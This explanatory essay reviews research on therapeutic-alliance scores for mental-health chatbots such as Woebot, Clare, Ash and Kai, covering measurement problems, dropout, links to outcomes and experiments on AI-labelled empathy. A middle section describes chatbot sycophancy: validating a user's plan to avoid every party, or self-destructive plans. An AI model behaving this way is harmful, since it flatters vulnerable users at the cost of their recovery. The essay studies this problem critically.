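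Clare, a German company's chatbot that people can phone or text, combines a large language model with rules that psychologists wrote for choosing exercises. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025) measured the alliance a few days after people signed up for Clare. The Therabot score comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau). *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) studied Pat, a generative chatbot that coaches parents of children with behavior problems.

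| Chatbot | Replies | People who rated it | When | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | Written in advance | 36,070 | Within 5 days | 3.36 |
| Wysa | Written in advance | 1,205 | Within 5 days | 3.64 |
| Clare | Generated, with rules | 348 | After 3 to 5 days | 3.76 |
| Therabot | Generated | Up to 106 | Over 4 weeks | 3.59 |
| Pat | Generated | 54 | Week 4 | 4.10 |

Pat's users rated it just as highly in week 8 (4.10) and almost as highly in week 12 (4.04), although only 20 people answered by then. These are the highest scores of any chatbot here, and Pat is also the only one people used alongside a human therapist. The parents attended live group sessions led by therapists, who also reviewed what each parent had done with Pat and assigned the next module. The parents' goodwill toward the therapists may have raised Pat's scores.

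Darcy and colleagues and Beatty and colleagues compared chatbots with human therapists on bond scores alone. The average was 3.84 for Woebot and 3.98 for Wysa, and Clare's was similar at 3.82. The studies of human therapists that the two papers cite found averages of 3.6 in face-to-face therapy for depression, 3.8 in group CBT, 4.0 among outpatients in individual therapy, and 4.1 in a treatment that combined CBT sessions with online material. The chatbots' averages are well within this range.

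### Why "comparable to a human therapist" doesn't follow

The human benchmarks are weaker than they look. The group CBT figure comes from 26 people being treated for chronic tinnitus, a persistent ringing in the ears. Chatbot researchers also take their 3.45 threshold for a "high" bond from that study. The 3.6 figure for depression comes from 24 people. Neither the Woebot nor the Wysa paper tested statistically whether the chatbot's scores differed from the human ones. These chatbots also score best on bond. Woebot's average for agreement on tasks, which is closer to the purpose of a CBT program, was only 2.99.

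Only a small share of the people who tried the chatbots also rated them. Woebot's 36,070 raters were about 20 percent of the 177,212 people eligible. Wysa invited 67,215 new users and analyzed answers from 1,205, or less than 2 percent, partly because it included only people with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Someone who finds a chatbot useless can delete it within a minute and never see the questionnaire. Clients leave human therapists too, but they have usually waited for an appointment, and perhaps paid for one, so a larger share of unimpressed clients probably remain in week two.

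Participants in the Therabot trial answered an advertisement and knew what they were testing. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent commentary on the trial, notes that volunteers were probably unusually open to AI and that about 27 percent of participants were already in some other treatment. Alliance ratings for Therabot averaged 3.59. Their standard deviation was 1.27, compared with about 0.8 for Woebot and Wysa, so some users must have felt a strong alliance and others very little. When Heinz and colleagues asked users directly how similar Therabot was to a real therapist, the average answer was 4.90 out of 7, which is favorable but more modest than the announcement suggests.

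Darcy and colleagues compared users' ratings of Woebot from the first five days with ratings that clients gave after two to eight weeks of therapy. This difference in timing makes the comparison less certain, but it doesn't clearly favor either side. Alliance scores often rise as treatment goes on, so Woebot might have scored higher later. But users have seldom had time to become bored or disappointed with a chatbot in the first few days, so its later scores might also have been lower.

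A bigger problem is that people judge a therapist and an app by different standards. Most people expect a therapist to remember what they said last week, but they may be impressed enough to give a chatbot a 4 for doing the same. Raw scores can therefore mislead. Woebot's average bond score, from people in their first five days with it, was 3.84, higher than the 3.6 from patients with depression who saw a therapist in person. The two groups probably used the scale differently, because otherwise a script would have formed at least as strong a bond in days as those therapists did face to face.

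Very high ratings can also hide differences. An average of 4.40 for mutual respect, with a standard deviation of 0.94, is possible only if more than half of Wysa's users chose 5, the highest rating. Those users could not have rated a human therapist any higher, even if they felt more respected by one. This ceiling effect matters for single statements about the bond, but it doesn't explain why the total scores resemble those for human therapists, because the totals are well below the maximum.

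Many of these researchers also had a stake in the results. Woebot's makers conducted the Woebot study, and the papers on Wysa and on Clare's early scores both list the chatbot's maker among the authors' affiliations. The makers disclosed this, and Darcy and colleagues name it as a limitation of the Woebot study, although they put "human-level bonds" in the title.

### Who stayed with Clare

A strong alliance after a few days would mean more if the people who reported it kept using the chatbot, but few of Clare's users did. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) followed them for eight weeks. Of 348 active users, 53 (15 percent) were still using Clare and answering questionnaires at four weeks, and 21 (6 percent) at eight weeks. Even the 53 who lasted four weeks called less often over time, averaging 1.8 calls in the first week and 0.4 in the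 fourth. A typical call took about three minutes.

The people who left had, on average, rated Clare higher early on than those who stayed. At the early assessment, the 348 active users gave Clare an average of 3.76. The 53 who went on to complete four weeks had given it 3.20, and the 21 who completed eight weeks had given it 2.91. The average among those 21 rose to 3.34 after eight weeks, still well below the larger group's early average.

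Distress may explain part of this. In the 2025 paper, users who were more anxious or depressed gave Clare higher early ratings (*r* = 0.37), as did lonelier users (*r* = 0.25). The more distressed users were also more likely to drop out. A distressed person might feel strongly about anything that responds kindly, then stop calling when it doesn't help or when the crisis passes. Someone's rating could count after only a three-to-six-minute onboarding call, so some of the early scores may have more to do with relief at having found something than with a working relationship.

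The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. All 21 people in the eight-week group should also be among the 53 in the four-week group, yet three of the 21 came from Germany and none of the 53 did. The 2025 paper also gives 348 as both the number of people who rated Clare early and the number who failed to complete the study, so it isn't clear whether the 348 include the people who stayed. But most of the people behind Clare's score of 3.76 stopped using it, or at least stopped answering questions about it, within weeks. They gave their ratings after five days and had little chance to work on anything with it after that.

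### Better understanding without a stronger bond

If the bond score reflects how well a counselor understands people, a chatbot that understands them better should score higher. Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested something close to this in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), randomly assigning 160 adults to two weeks with either the usual rule-based Woebot or a version that used a large language model. Both versions offered the same few exercises. When a user described a problem, Woebot summarized it and asked whether the summary was right.

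Users confirmed that the generative version had understood them 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the rule-based version. Yet the bond scores hardly differed. After three days, the generative version averaged 3.8 and the rule-based version 3.6, and both averaged 3.9 at the end of the trial.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. With about 80 people in each group, the true gap at the end could be around a third of a point in either direction. The generative version was also tightly constrained. It ran on a model that was dated when the trial began in October 2023, and software checked every message before the user saw it, so the trial doesn't show how people would bond with a chatbot that talks freely. Participants don't seem to have noticed which version they had. In the generative group, 66 percent guessed correctly, compared with 34 percent in the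 rule-based group, which is what we would see if about two thirds of each group guessed "generative". Still, the trial suggests that users' bond ratings depend less on being accurately understood than the theory of the alliance implies.

Scores across different chatbots also suggest that alliance questionnaires may not measure the quality of the relationship well. Wysa, which uses prewritten replies, scored slightly higher than Therabot, which composes its own. The samples differ too much to rank the two, but generative chatbots can converse far better than scripted ones, and a questionnaire that measured the quality of the relationship should probably have reflected more of that improvement.

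### Workbooks, apps and scales made for software

Some of a chatbot's alliance score may not come from conversation, because people also report an alliance with programs that don't converse. Bernaerts and colleagues mention two studies that measured people's alliance with a meditation app they used without human support. *Working alliance inventory applied to virtual and augmented reality (WAI-VAR)* adapts the inventory to those technologies. Although the scale starts at 1, we therefore can't assume that a lifeless object would score 1 or that any higher score indicates a relationship.

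A better way to measure what conversation adds is to ask the same questions about a chatbot and a workbook. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes one trial that did this. Users of XiaoE, the Chinese CBT chatbot, reported a significantly stronger alliance than people who had an e-book, though the researchers used their own questions instead of a standard scale. Darcy and colleagues also found higher bond ratings for Woebot than earlier researchers had found for internet CBT without human support. Conversation, or at least a friendly robot character, seems to raise these ratings.

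Other researchers have designed scales for software. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory has six statements that users rate from 1 to 7, for a total between 6 and 42. Its developers tested it with an unguided smartphone app, so the statements don't depend on a conversation. Bernaerts and colleagues translated it into Dutch for their Belgian survey, in which most people used ChatGPT. Members of the public averaged 29.1 and psychology students 26.4. The midpoint is 24, so a typical user agreed only mildly that they had an alliance with their chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages would be about 3.6 and 3.3, close to the scores for purpose-built chatbots, but the conversion is rough and the statements differ.

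More frequent users in the Belgian survey reported a somewhat stronger alliance (correlations of 0.26 for the public and 0.36 for students). But among the 53 people who used Clare for four weeks, those who sent more messages reported a weaker one. Researchers therefore can't infer the strength of the alliance from how much someone uses a chatbot, or infer use from the strength of the alliance.

The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure is longer, with 25 statements about bond, partnership, confidence, openness and the user's own initiative. Its developers removed statements that make no sense for an app and wrote new ones. On its scale from 1 to 7, researchers treat scores of 5 or more as a strong alliance and scores around 4 as moderate. The 21 people who stayed with Clare for eight weeks averaged 4.96, just short of strong. Yet their average bond score on the adapted Working Alliance Inventory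 was 3.61, which is high by the tinnitus study's threshold. Schäfer and colleagues doubt that either scale measures the same thing with an AI as with a therapist. They think the scores may partly reflect users' expectations, satisfaction, or tendency to see the program as human.

### Agreement with a program that never disagrees

More radically, Brünahl and two coauthors argue in *From Alliance to Nexus* (2026) that alliance scales shouldn't be used with today's chatbots at all. They start from the fact that a good therapist sometimes challenges the client, even at the risk of a rupture. When therapist and client agree on a goal, their agreement is meaningful because either might have refused.

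Chatbots tend toward sycophancy, so their agreement may mean very little. Suppose a user gets nervous at parties and wants to feel better by turning down every invitation. A sycophantic chatbot helps write the excuses, and the user gives it a 5 for agreement on goals. A CBT therapist would object, since avoiding parties usually keeps the fear going, and might get a 3 that week despite being the better counselor. Brünahl and coauthors conclude that apparent agreement on goals is only "goal mirroring", and that the bond is a feeling of being on the same side.

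They propose the term "digital therapeutic nexus" for the connection between a user and an AI system, and divide it into three levels. At the informational level, the system answers questions like a search engine. At the supportive level, it expresses sympathy, asks follow-up questions and offers general advice, but avoids confrontation. They consider this the most dangerous level, because users may become attached to a system that will also validate self-destructive plans. At the transformational level, the system draws on the user's history, challenges them when there is reason to, and notices and repairs ruptures in the relationship. If a user can't sleep after a divorce, a system at the supportive level would offer sympathy and sleep tips, while one at the transformational level would ask about the details of the divorce and who is around to help, then work out a plan with the user.

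Brünahl and coauthors want researchers to first classify a chatbot's conversations with a checklist, and to measure the alliance only if they reach the transformational level. They think no current system has reached it.

Sycophancy can't explain the scores reported so far, although it is a real problem. Woebot and Wysa got high ratings with prewritten CBT exercises, which can do little to flatter users by adopting whatever goals they type. Some of the exercises ask users to question their own thoughts. Woebot's users also didn't approve of everything, since they gave it only 2.88 for setting goals together. Clare's users made fewer distinctions, with averages for bond, goals and tasks all between 3.73 and 3.82. This looks more like a general liking for the program than three separate judgments.

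The proposed threshold would also exclude a lot of good human therapy. According to the checklist, a user at the transformational level shows discomfort when challenged, and the user and system then resolve it. But a client with panic attacks may accept the therapist's plan at once, do the exercises and recover without any disagreement. This client and therapist still have an alliance to measure. The counselor's willingness to object to a bad plan is what matters, and a researcher can't observe that in a conversation where no bad plan came up.

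Chatbots also may not be stuck at the supportive level. Brünahl and coauthors rely partly on a 2024 comparison in which chatbots' replies came across as more empathetic than therapists' replies, while therapists asked more clarifying questions and did more to explore harmful patterns. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, and the paper acknowledges that some developers are working to reduce sycophancy. Some respondents to the Belgian survey, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, still named sycophancy among their bad experiences. One respondent used a chatbot specifically to challenge their own thoughts. But 14 others volunteered that they liked chatbots for being compliant or never judging them, so a chatbot that pushed back more might lose some users, as Brünahl and coauthors also suggest.

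Measuring the alliance now, rather than waiting for chatbots to improve, would make it easier to tell whether they do. Researchers could test whether the scales measure what they should by randomly assigning users to a chatbot that accepts any goal or to one that politely objects, with reasons, when a goal is likely to backfire. Independent clinicians would then judge the resulting plans. If users rated their alliance with the agreeable chatbot higher but the clinicians preferred the other chatbot's plans, the scores would be measuring how much users enjoy getting their way. A second rating a few weeks later would show whether users come to value the objections, as clients of a good therapist often do.

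## Whether alliance scores with chatbots predict improvement

In human therapy, clients who rate the alliance highly tend to recover better, with a correlation of 0.278. If users' ratings of a chatbot predicted recovery about as well, it would be more plausible that feeling understood helps people even when nobody is there to understand them. If the ratings did not predict recovery at all, they would look more like a measure of customer satisfaction. Few researchers have checked. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the Therabot team had alliance scores but did not examine whether they were linked to outcomes.

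### CanRelax

Schläpfer and colleagues studied CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation and mindfulness to people with cancer. Users choose from seven guided exercises, and a rule-based chatbot called Lumy coaches them once a week. The designers wanted users to bond with Lumy, so they wrote it to use people's nicknames, express empathy and celebrate their achievements. Users knew that Lumy was a chatbot and had no contact with the research team unless they needed technical help, so any alliance they reported was with a program. In the Selfapy trial, by contrast, people without a therapist could still write to staff.

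Users rated the alliance in week 4 and their distress in week 10. The distress scale runs from 0 to 45 and combines the GAD-7 with the PHQ-9, minus its question about suicidal thoughts. Among the 117 people with complete data, average distress fell from 16.2 to 11.9. The researchers then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely alliance and later distress are related after adjusting for starting distress, sex, age and expectations of the app. A negative correlation means people with a stronger alliance tended to end up less distressed.

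| Part of the alliance | Average rating (1 to 5) | Correlation with distress in week 10 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.04 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Goals | 3.46 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Tasks | 2.79 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Total | 3.43 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |

The square of −0.18 is 0.032, so alliance accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in later distress that the other factors leave unexplained. The paper reports about 5 percent, which would require a correlation of about −0.22. A person whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger than an otherwise similar person's would finish at most about 1.2 points lower on the 45-point scale.

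The link between alliance and outcome for CanRelax is weak, but not clearly weaker than in human therapy. Alliance measured in the first five sessions with a human therapist has a correlation of only 0.22 with outcome. The confidence interval for CanRelax includes 0.22 and also just reaches zero, so we can't tell from this study whether an alliance with a program predicts recovery as well as an alliance with a person does, or not at all.

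People who expected more from the app at the start also rated the alliance higher in week 4, so part of the score reflects their initial optimism. But optimism doesn't seem to explain the link between alliance and distress. The correlation was −0.15 when the researchers adjusted only for starting distress, and slightly stronger when they also adjusted for expectations, sex and age.

A more serious problem is that Schläpfer and colleagues adjusted for distress at the start but not in week 4, when people rated the alliance. As in human therapy, people who already felt better may have rated the alliance more highly for that reason. The researchers acknowledge this and cite a study of human therapy in which the alliance predicted outcomes independently of early improvement, but nobody has shown that for Lumy.

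The analysis also leaves out 160 of the 277 people in the data because their follow-up answers were incomplete. They were similar to the others at the start. Schläpfer and colleagues think including them would have strengthened the link between alliance and improvement, since people who got nothing from the app probably rated it poorly and left. That is plausible, but people also stop using an app because they feel better. If some of those people had never liked Lumy, including them would have weakened the link.

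### Why the bond predicted least

CanRelax users rated the bond highest of the parts of the alliance, but it had the weakest link with their later distress. The same was true for people who used Selfapy without a therapist, and agreement on tasks correlated most strongly with their improvement. Schläpfer and colleagues cite several other studies of online programs that found this pattern.

One explanation they offer is that so many people gave the bond top marks. At least a quarter chose 5 for every bond statement, and a scale can't distinguish between people who are all at its upper end. But bond ratings varied more than task and goal ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.95 compared with about 0.75, so there was plenty of variation that could have predicted distress.

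They also suggest that the bond may result from early improvement instead of causing later improvement. This could be true, but it wouldn't explain a weak correlation. People who improve early usually remain better off later, so if early improvement produced the bond, people with a stronger bond in week 4 should have been less distressed in week 10.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. The bond statements named Lumy, while the task and goal statements named the CanRelax app, and a person's fondness for Lumy need not match how often they do the exercises. The task statements also cover whether people are gaining new ways of looking at their problem and can see how they might change, so anyone who agrees with them is partly reporting that the treatment has begun to work. Task ratings may predict later distress because they measure early benefit, in which case they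 are weak evidence about a relationship.

We also can't be sure that the bond matters less. The researchers didn't test whether the three correlations differ, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The results somewhat favor the view of Montemayor and colleagues that exercises can help while the apparent relationship adds little. But the bond correlation could still be −0.27, about what Inzlicht and colleagues would expect. The results for the 19 men in the study are even less certain. Among them, a stronger bond with Lumy was associated with slightly more distress (a correlation of 0.11), but the confidence interval is −0.41 to 0.57.

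### The Ash studies

The results for Ash, Slingshot AI's generative chatbot, look stronger at first. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they started using Ash. Alliance scores in week 2 accounted for 9 percent of the variation in depression and 11 percent in anxiety in week 6. These are equivalent to correlations of about −0.30 and −0.33, slightly stronger than in human therapy. A user whose alliance score was one standard deviation higher finished about 1.8 points lower on the PHQ-9.

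But much of the improvement had probably happened before users rated the alliance. Depression scores fell by an average of 4.7 points over six weeks. According to the researchers' model, the fall in the first two weeks was 2.6 to 2.8 points larger than in weeks 3–4 or weeks 5–6. If so, scores had already fallen by more than 3 points by the end of week 2. The paper describes no adjustment for this early improvement, so users who already felt better may simply have given Ash credit for it.

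The researchers also sorted users into three groups by how their depression, anxiety, social contact and everyday activity changed over the following year. The table shows each group's average alliance score, converted to the 1-to-5 scale.

| Group | Users | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidly improving | 17 | 4.40 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| Improving | 111 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 4.21 |
| Non-responding | 171 | 3.53 | 3.58 | 3.71 |

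People who gave Ash a higher alliance score in week 2 were more likely to be in one of the improving groups. But the non-responding group, which was more than half of the sample, gave Ash an average of 3.53, almost as high as Therabot's 3.59, so a chatbot can evidently get such a score from people it isn't helping much.

Between weeks 2 and 6, alliance scores rose by about 0.2 points in all three groups, including the one that didn't respond. So users don't seem to need to keep improving to warm to Ash. The groups' scores already differed in week 2, perhaps because some people had felt relief within days or were more open to AI to begin with.

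The study had no comparison group, and about a quarter of the users were also in psychotherapy, which may account for some of their improvement. Slingshot AI helped fund the research, and three of the five authors work or used to work there.

A larger study of Ash adds less than its size suggests because it had no control group and didn't examine whether users with higher alliance ratings improved more. Van Swearingen and colleagues measured the alliance in 1,284 users with a single statement about working toward agreed goals, which doesn't measure the bond. The average rating rose from 3.38 after the first session to 3.64 in week 4 (*d* = 0.20). First-session ratings accounted for only 15 percent of the variation in week 4 ratings.

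Ash users who sent more messages reported a stronger alliance in week 4, after adjustment for their first rating. They didn't report significantly better sleep, relationships or life satisfaction, and they didn't leave home on significantly more days. Users who opened the app on more days did better on all of these measures and reported a stronger alliance. Someone might therefore talk to Ash at length, come to feel that they share a goal with it, and be no closer to reaching it. However, these links are so weak that the difference between messages and days may not appear in another sample. The users were also unusually keen, using Ash on about 18 of the 28 days.

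### Kai and the case for engagement

An alliance might help people indirectly, by getting them to keep using a program. Tremain, McEnery and colleagues (2020) suggested this before generative chatbots were common, in *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses*. In their review, the alliance seemed less directly linked to outcomes in digital programs than in face-to-face therapy.

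The Kai trial appears to support this idea. According to the abstract by Shoshani and colleagues, the alliance was associated with engagement (β = 0.31) and with symptom improvement (β = −0.58). These standardized coefficients give the change in one variable, in standard deviations, when another is one standard deviation higher. The main figure, −0.58, is easy to misread. Taken at face value, it means that the alliance with Kai predicted improvement about twice as strongly as the alliance with a therapist does.

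ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) assigns the numbers differently, with 0.31 for the link between alliance and engagement, −0.58 for the link between engagement and improvement, and −0.18 for the indirect path from alliance through engagement to improvement. This version is almost certainly right, because an indirect effect is the product of its two steps, and 0.31 times −0.58 is −0.18. The large figure, −0.58, therefore describes how closely improvement went with using Kai. Students who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher used Kai more and, through that use, improved by only about 0.18 standard deviations more.

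Even the −0.18 can't be compared with the 0.278 from human therapy. It covers only one path and leaves out any direct link between alliance and improvement. The study also used structural equation modeling, which often corrects for measurement error, and that correction tends to make coefficients larger than ordinary correlations. The students rated Kai on 15 statements adapted from the Counselor Rating Scale instead of filling in the Working Alliance Inventory. Those statements cover warmth, empathy and professionalism, so the score is closer to a measure of bond than of agreement about goals and tasks.

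Neither the abstract nor ReachMD reports when students rated their alliance with Kai, which is the detail that matters most. Dolan reports that students completed the symptom questionnaires at the start, after 12 weeks and three months later. They couldn't rate Kai before using it, so if they answered the alliance questions at the same times, they first did so after 12 weeks at the earliest. By then, as in the Selfapy trial, they would have used the program and known whether they felt better. Neither the abstract nor ReachMD mentions an adjustment for early improvement.

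The same team later proposed that more vulnerable students gained more from Kai because they used it more, an explanation that doesn't involve the alliance. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) combined loneliness, low social support and insecure attachment into one measure of vulnerability. More vulnerable students sent Kai more messages (β = 0.41), and students who sent more messages had larger reductions in anxiety (β = −0.44). After accounting for the number of messages, vulnerability had almost no remaining link with anxiety (β = −0.02).

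The relationship may still have played a role, since lonely students may have written more because they enjoyed Kai's company. The model included no measure of how students felt about Kai, so it can't show whether this happened. The researchers also advise caution because they devised this analysis after the trial and hadn't preregistered it.

The results for post-traumatic stress give another reason to doubt that sending messages caused the improvement. These symptoms fell no more with Kai than on the waitlist, so Kai apparently had no effect on them. Yet students who sent more messages finished with fewer of these symptoms, after adjustment for their initial symptoms (β = −0.17). The simplest explanation is that students who were going to recover anyway also wrote more, perhaps because they were more motivated or had more energy. The link between messages and anxiety was stronger (β = −0.39),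 but the same explanation may account for part of it.

Heavier use doesn't always go with improvement, either. Among the non-responding Ash users, those who used Ash more in a given fortnight improved less in it, by about 0.8 PHQ-9 points for each standard deviation of use. People may well talk to a chatbot more in a bad week. In the improving group, more use went with slightly more improvement in depression (a slope of about −0.5) and practically no difference in anxiety. The much larger figure for depression that Hull and colleagues' text gives for this group (−1.30) is the difference between its slope and the non-responders' slope.

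### Satisfied students with rising anxiety

In the Kai trial, 91 percent of the students in group therapy called it helpful, although their anxiety rose as much as that of students on the waitlist. In the same group, 88 percent said they had learned new ways of coping, compared with 91 percent of the students who used Kai. According to Dolan, students also rated Kai as warm and professional as the psychologists who led the groups.

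No one could have guessed from the ratings of warmth or the answers about coping that anxiety fell in one group and rose in the other. The two treatments did differ in how many students wanted to continue (76 percent with Kai, 58 percent in group therapy), but that could be because group therapy required traveling to a weekly meeting, which some students complained about.

Group therapy left the students about 1.25 points less depressed than the waitlist group after 12 weeks, so they may have been right that it helped them with something. But researchers can't tell from a general sense of being helped which symptoms improved. Nor can they tell from the 92 percent of Kai's users who described their conversations as supportive and nonjudgmental.

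### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies assigned anyone to a stronger or weaker alliance. Researchers can't do that directly, but they could do it indirectly in a trial that assigns people to a warm or a neutral chatbot offering the same exercises. Such a trial would test the effect of alliance only if the two versions produced clearly different alliance scores, which may be difficult. When Campellone and colleagues gave Woebot a language model that understood users far better, bond scores hardly changed.

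The size of that difference determines how many people a trial needs. Suppose warmth raises the alliance by half a standard deviation, and the correlation in human therapy is entirely causal, so that each standard deviation of alliance reduces symptoms by 0.278 standard deviations. Warmth would then reduce symptoms by about 0.14 standard deviations, and researchers would need roughly 1,600 people to detect this reliably. If the effect of alliance is only as large as the CanRelax correlation, they would need about 3,900. Researchers could first run a small pilot of several chatbot versions and pick the two that differ most in alliance, provided both explain the exercises equally well.

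Researchers would also need to measure alliance and symptoms often, starting within the first few days. A single rating in week 2 or week 4 may come after most of the improvement, as it probably did with Ash. With weekly ratings, they could compare each person's scores from one week to the next, as Flückiger and colleagues did for human therapy.

*Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to AI-delivered CBT, AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy or a waitlist for four weeks. Both AI therapy groups rated the alliance weekly with six questions, and all participants reported their social anxiety weekly. On average, the alliance formed early and then stayed about the same while symptoms fell, which is some evidence against the idea that people rate a chatbot more highly as they recover. But individual ratings could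 still have risen or fallen, and the paper doesn't analyze how each person's alliance and symptoms changed from week to week. Symptoms also fell on the waitlist, and neither AI therapy was significantly better than waiting at the end of the four weeks.

The Swedish researchers encrypted all conversations on participants' own phones, so they couldn't measure how much anyone used the program. A trial of warmth would have to record at least how many days people used the program and how many exercises they did, though it could keep the conversations private. It could also test the engagement explanation by sending extra reminders to a randomly chosen half of each group. If the reminders led people to do more exercises and their symptoms fell, engagement would be a cause of improvement.

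In every study that compared alliance with symptoms, the same people rated both. A person who tends to choose favorable answers, or who fills in the questionnaires on a good day, will report a strong alliance and mild symptoms even if neither affects the other. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* makes a related criticism of the Kai trial, in which no clinician rated the outcomes. Clinicians who don't know which chatbot a person used should therefore assess symptoms too, in interviews before the trial and at its end.

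Interviews have a drawback in a trial about one-sided help because they are human contact. If everyone has the same interviews, the interviews won't favor either chatbot, but they might give people enough human connection that the chatbot's warmth matters less. Researchers could limit this effect by keeping the interviews short and factual, and by giving a randomly chosen part of each group only the final interview.

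Researchers would also have to keep contacting people who stop using the chatbot. People who stopped using Clare had initially rated it more highly than those who stayed. If people feel strongly about a warm chatbot at first and then leave, a trial that counts only those who remain could miss the chatbot's main effect.

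## Experiments that change who the user believes is answering

Researchers can't easily assign people a stronger or weaker alliance with a chatbot, but they can change whom people think they are talking to. If two groups read equally good replies and only one group believes a person wrote them, any difference in how the groups feel comes from that belief. These experiments come closer than the chatbot trials to isolating what people lose when no person is answering, though most measure only how people feel a few minutes later.

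When people don't know who wrote a reply, they usually rate AI's higher than a person's. They rate the same reply lower if they think AI wrote it. When they can choose, most ask for a person, even if they then prefer what AI writes. These findings can seem contradictory, but they concern separate matters, which are the quality of the words, the effect of believing AI wrote them, and the choice of whom to turn to. News reports often treat these as one.

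### How AI's words compare when nobody knows the author

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments. In the first, 54 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a reply from GPT-4 and one from a person the researchers had picked for writing compassionately. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated GPT-4's replies 4.08 for compassion on average and the human replies 3.50 (*d* = 0.73). In a later experiment, GPT-4's replies also scored higher than those of trained volunteers from Toronto crisis lines, by 0.83 points when the raters didn't know who had written what. But only five volunteers took part, and their training is for phone calls. Their written replies did no better than those of the selected laypeople.

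*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. Thirteen professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, wrote replies to 18 scenes from couple therapy, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. The therapists voted for the best human reply to each scene, and the researchers picked ChatGPT's best. A panel of 830 Americans could barely tell the two apart, correctly identifying the source of 56 percent of the therapists' replies and 51 percent of ChatGPT's. On a scale from 5 to 35 that covered empathy, understanding and similar qualities, ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' averaged 26.1.

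The paper calls this difference large (*d* = 1.63), but ratings of similar replies vary by about 3 points in its model, which would put the effect closer to 0.5. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long, and its prompt defined the qualities that the panel would score. Hatch and colleagues also used software to score the replies for empathy, and ChatGPT's advantage fell from 0.75 to 0.25 after they adjusted for length and types of word. Both of these figures are imprecise because there were only 36 replies to compare.

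Professionals, like the panel, seem to prefer AI's answers. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed clinicians rated answers to letters from a newspaper advice column without knowing who had written them. They rated AI's answers higher than the expert's for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and motivation to help, with no significant difference in scientific quality. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people who read replies about verbal harassment felt more heard after AI's replies than after human experts' (*d* = 0.82) and more able to cope (*d* = 1.15).

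Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, cite a meta-analysis that puts AI's average advantage in short empathic replies at 0.55. They add that offering people incentives to write better replies doesn't close the gap, so laziness probably doesn't explain it. Still, this doesn't make ChatGPT the better counselor, because a therapist's best response in a session may be a short question, which looks worse in writing than three warm paragraphs.

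### The discount for an AI label

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had participants talk with a partner about either a personal concern or their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, because chatbots couldn't yet hold such a conversation, but the researchers told some participants that theirs was a chatbot. Ho reports in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that people who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who talked about their schedules. The benefit was the same whether they thought their partner was a person or a chatbot.

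This result suggests that believing somebody is there makes no difference, but the experiment was small. *Replika in the Metaverse* gives the sample as 98 people, or about 49 for each kind of supposed partner. A much larger experiment later found an effect of 0.34, which an experiment with 98 people has only about a 40 percent chance of detecting. A dissertation from the same year (Ho, 2018) also reports that people's disclosure and future well-being did depend on who the partner was.

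Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a reply and who participants were told had written it. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from Bing Chat or from a person, with a label that was sometimes false. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were true, according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' account of the experiment, people felt equally heard by AI and by a person, so the better wording of the AI replies roughly offset the effect of the AI label.

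*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of label experiments, nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies throughout, whatever participants were told. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote back, and then rated the reply. Those who thought a person had written to them found the reply more empathic (*d* = 0.34), so the average person in that group gave a higher rating than about 63 percent of the other group. The difference appeared with short and long replies, with different delays and with several language models.

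In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025), a Stanford doctoral student, repeated this first study with a newer model. When participants believed an AI was answering, ratings dropped by about 0.7 points on a 10-point scale, slightly more than in the original study. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a smaller drop for medical advice.

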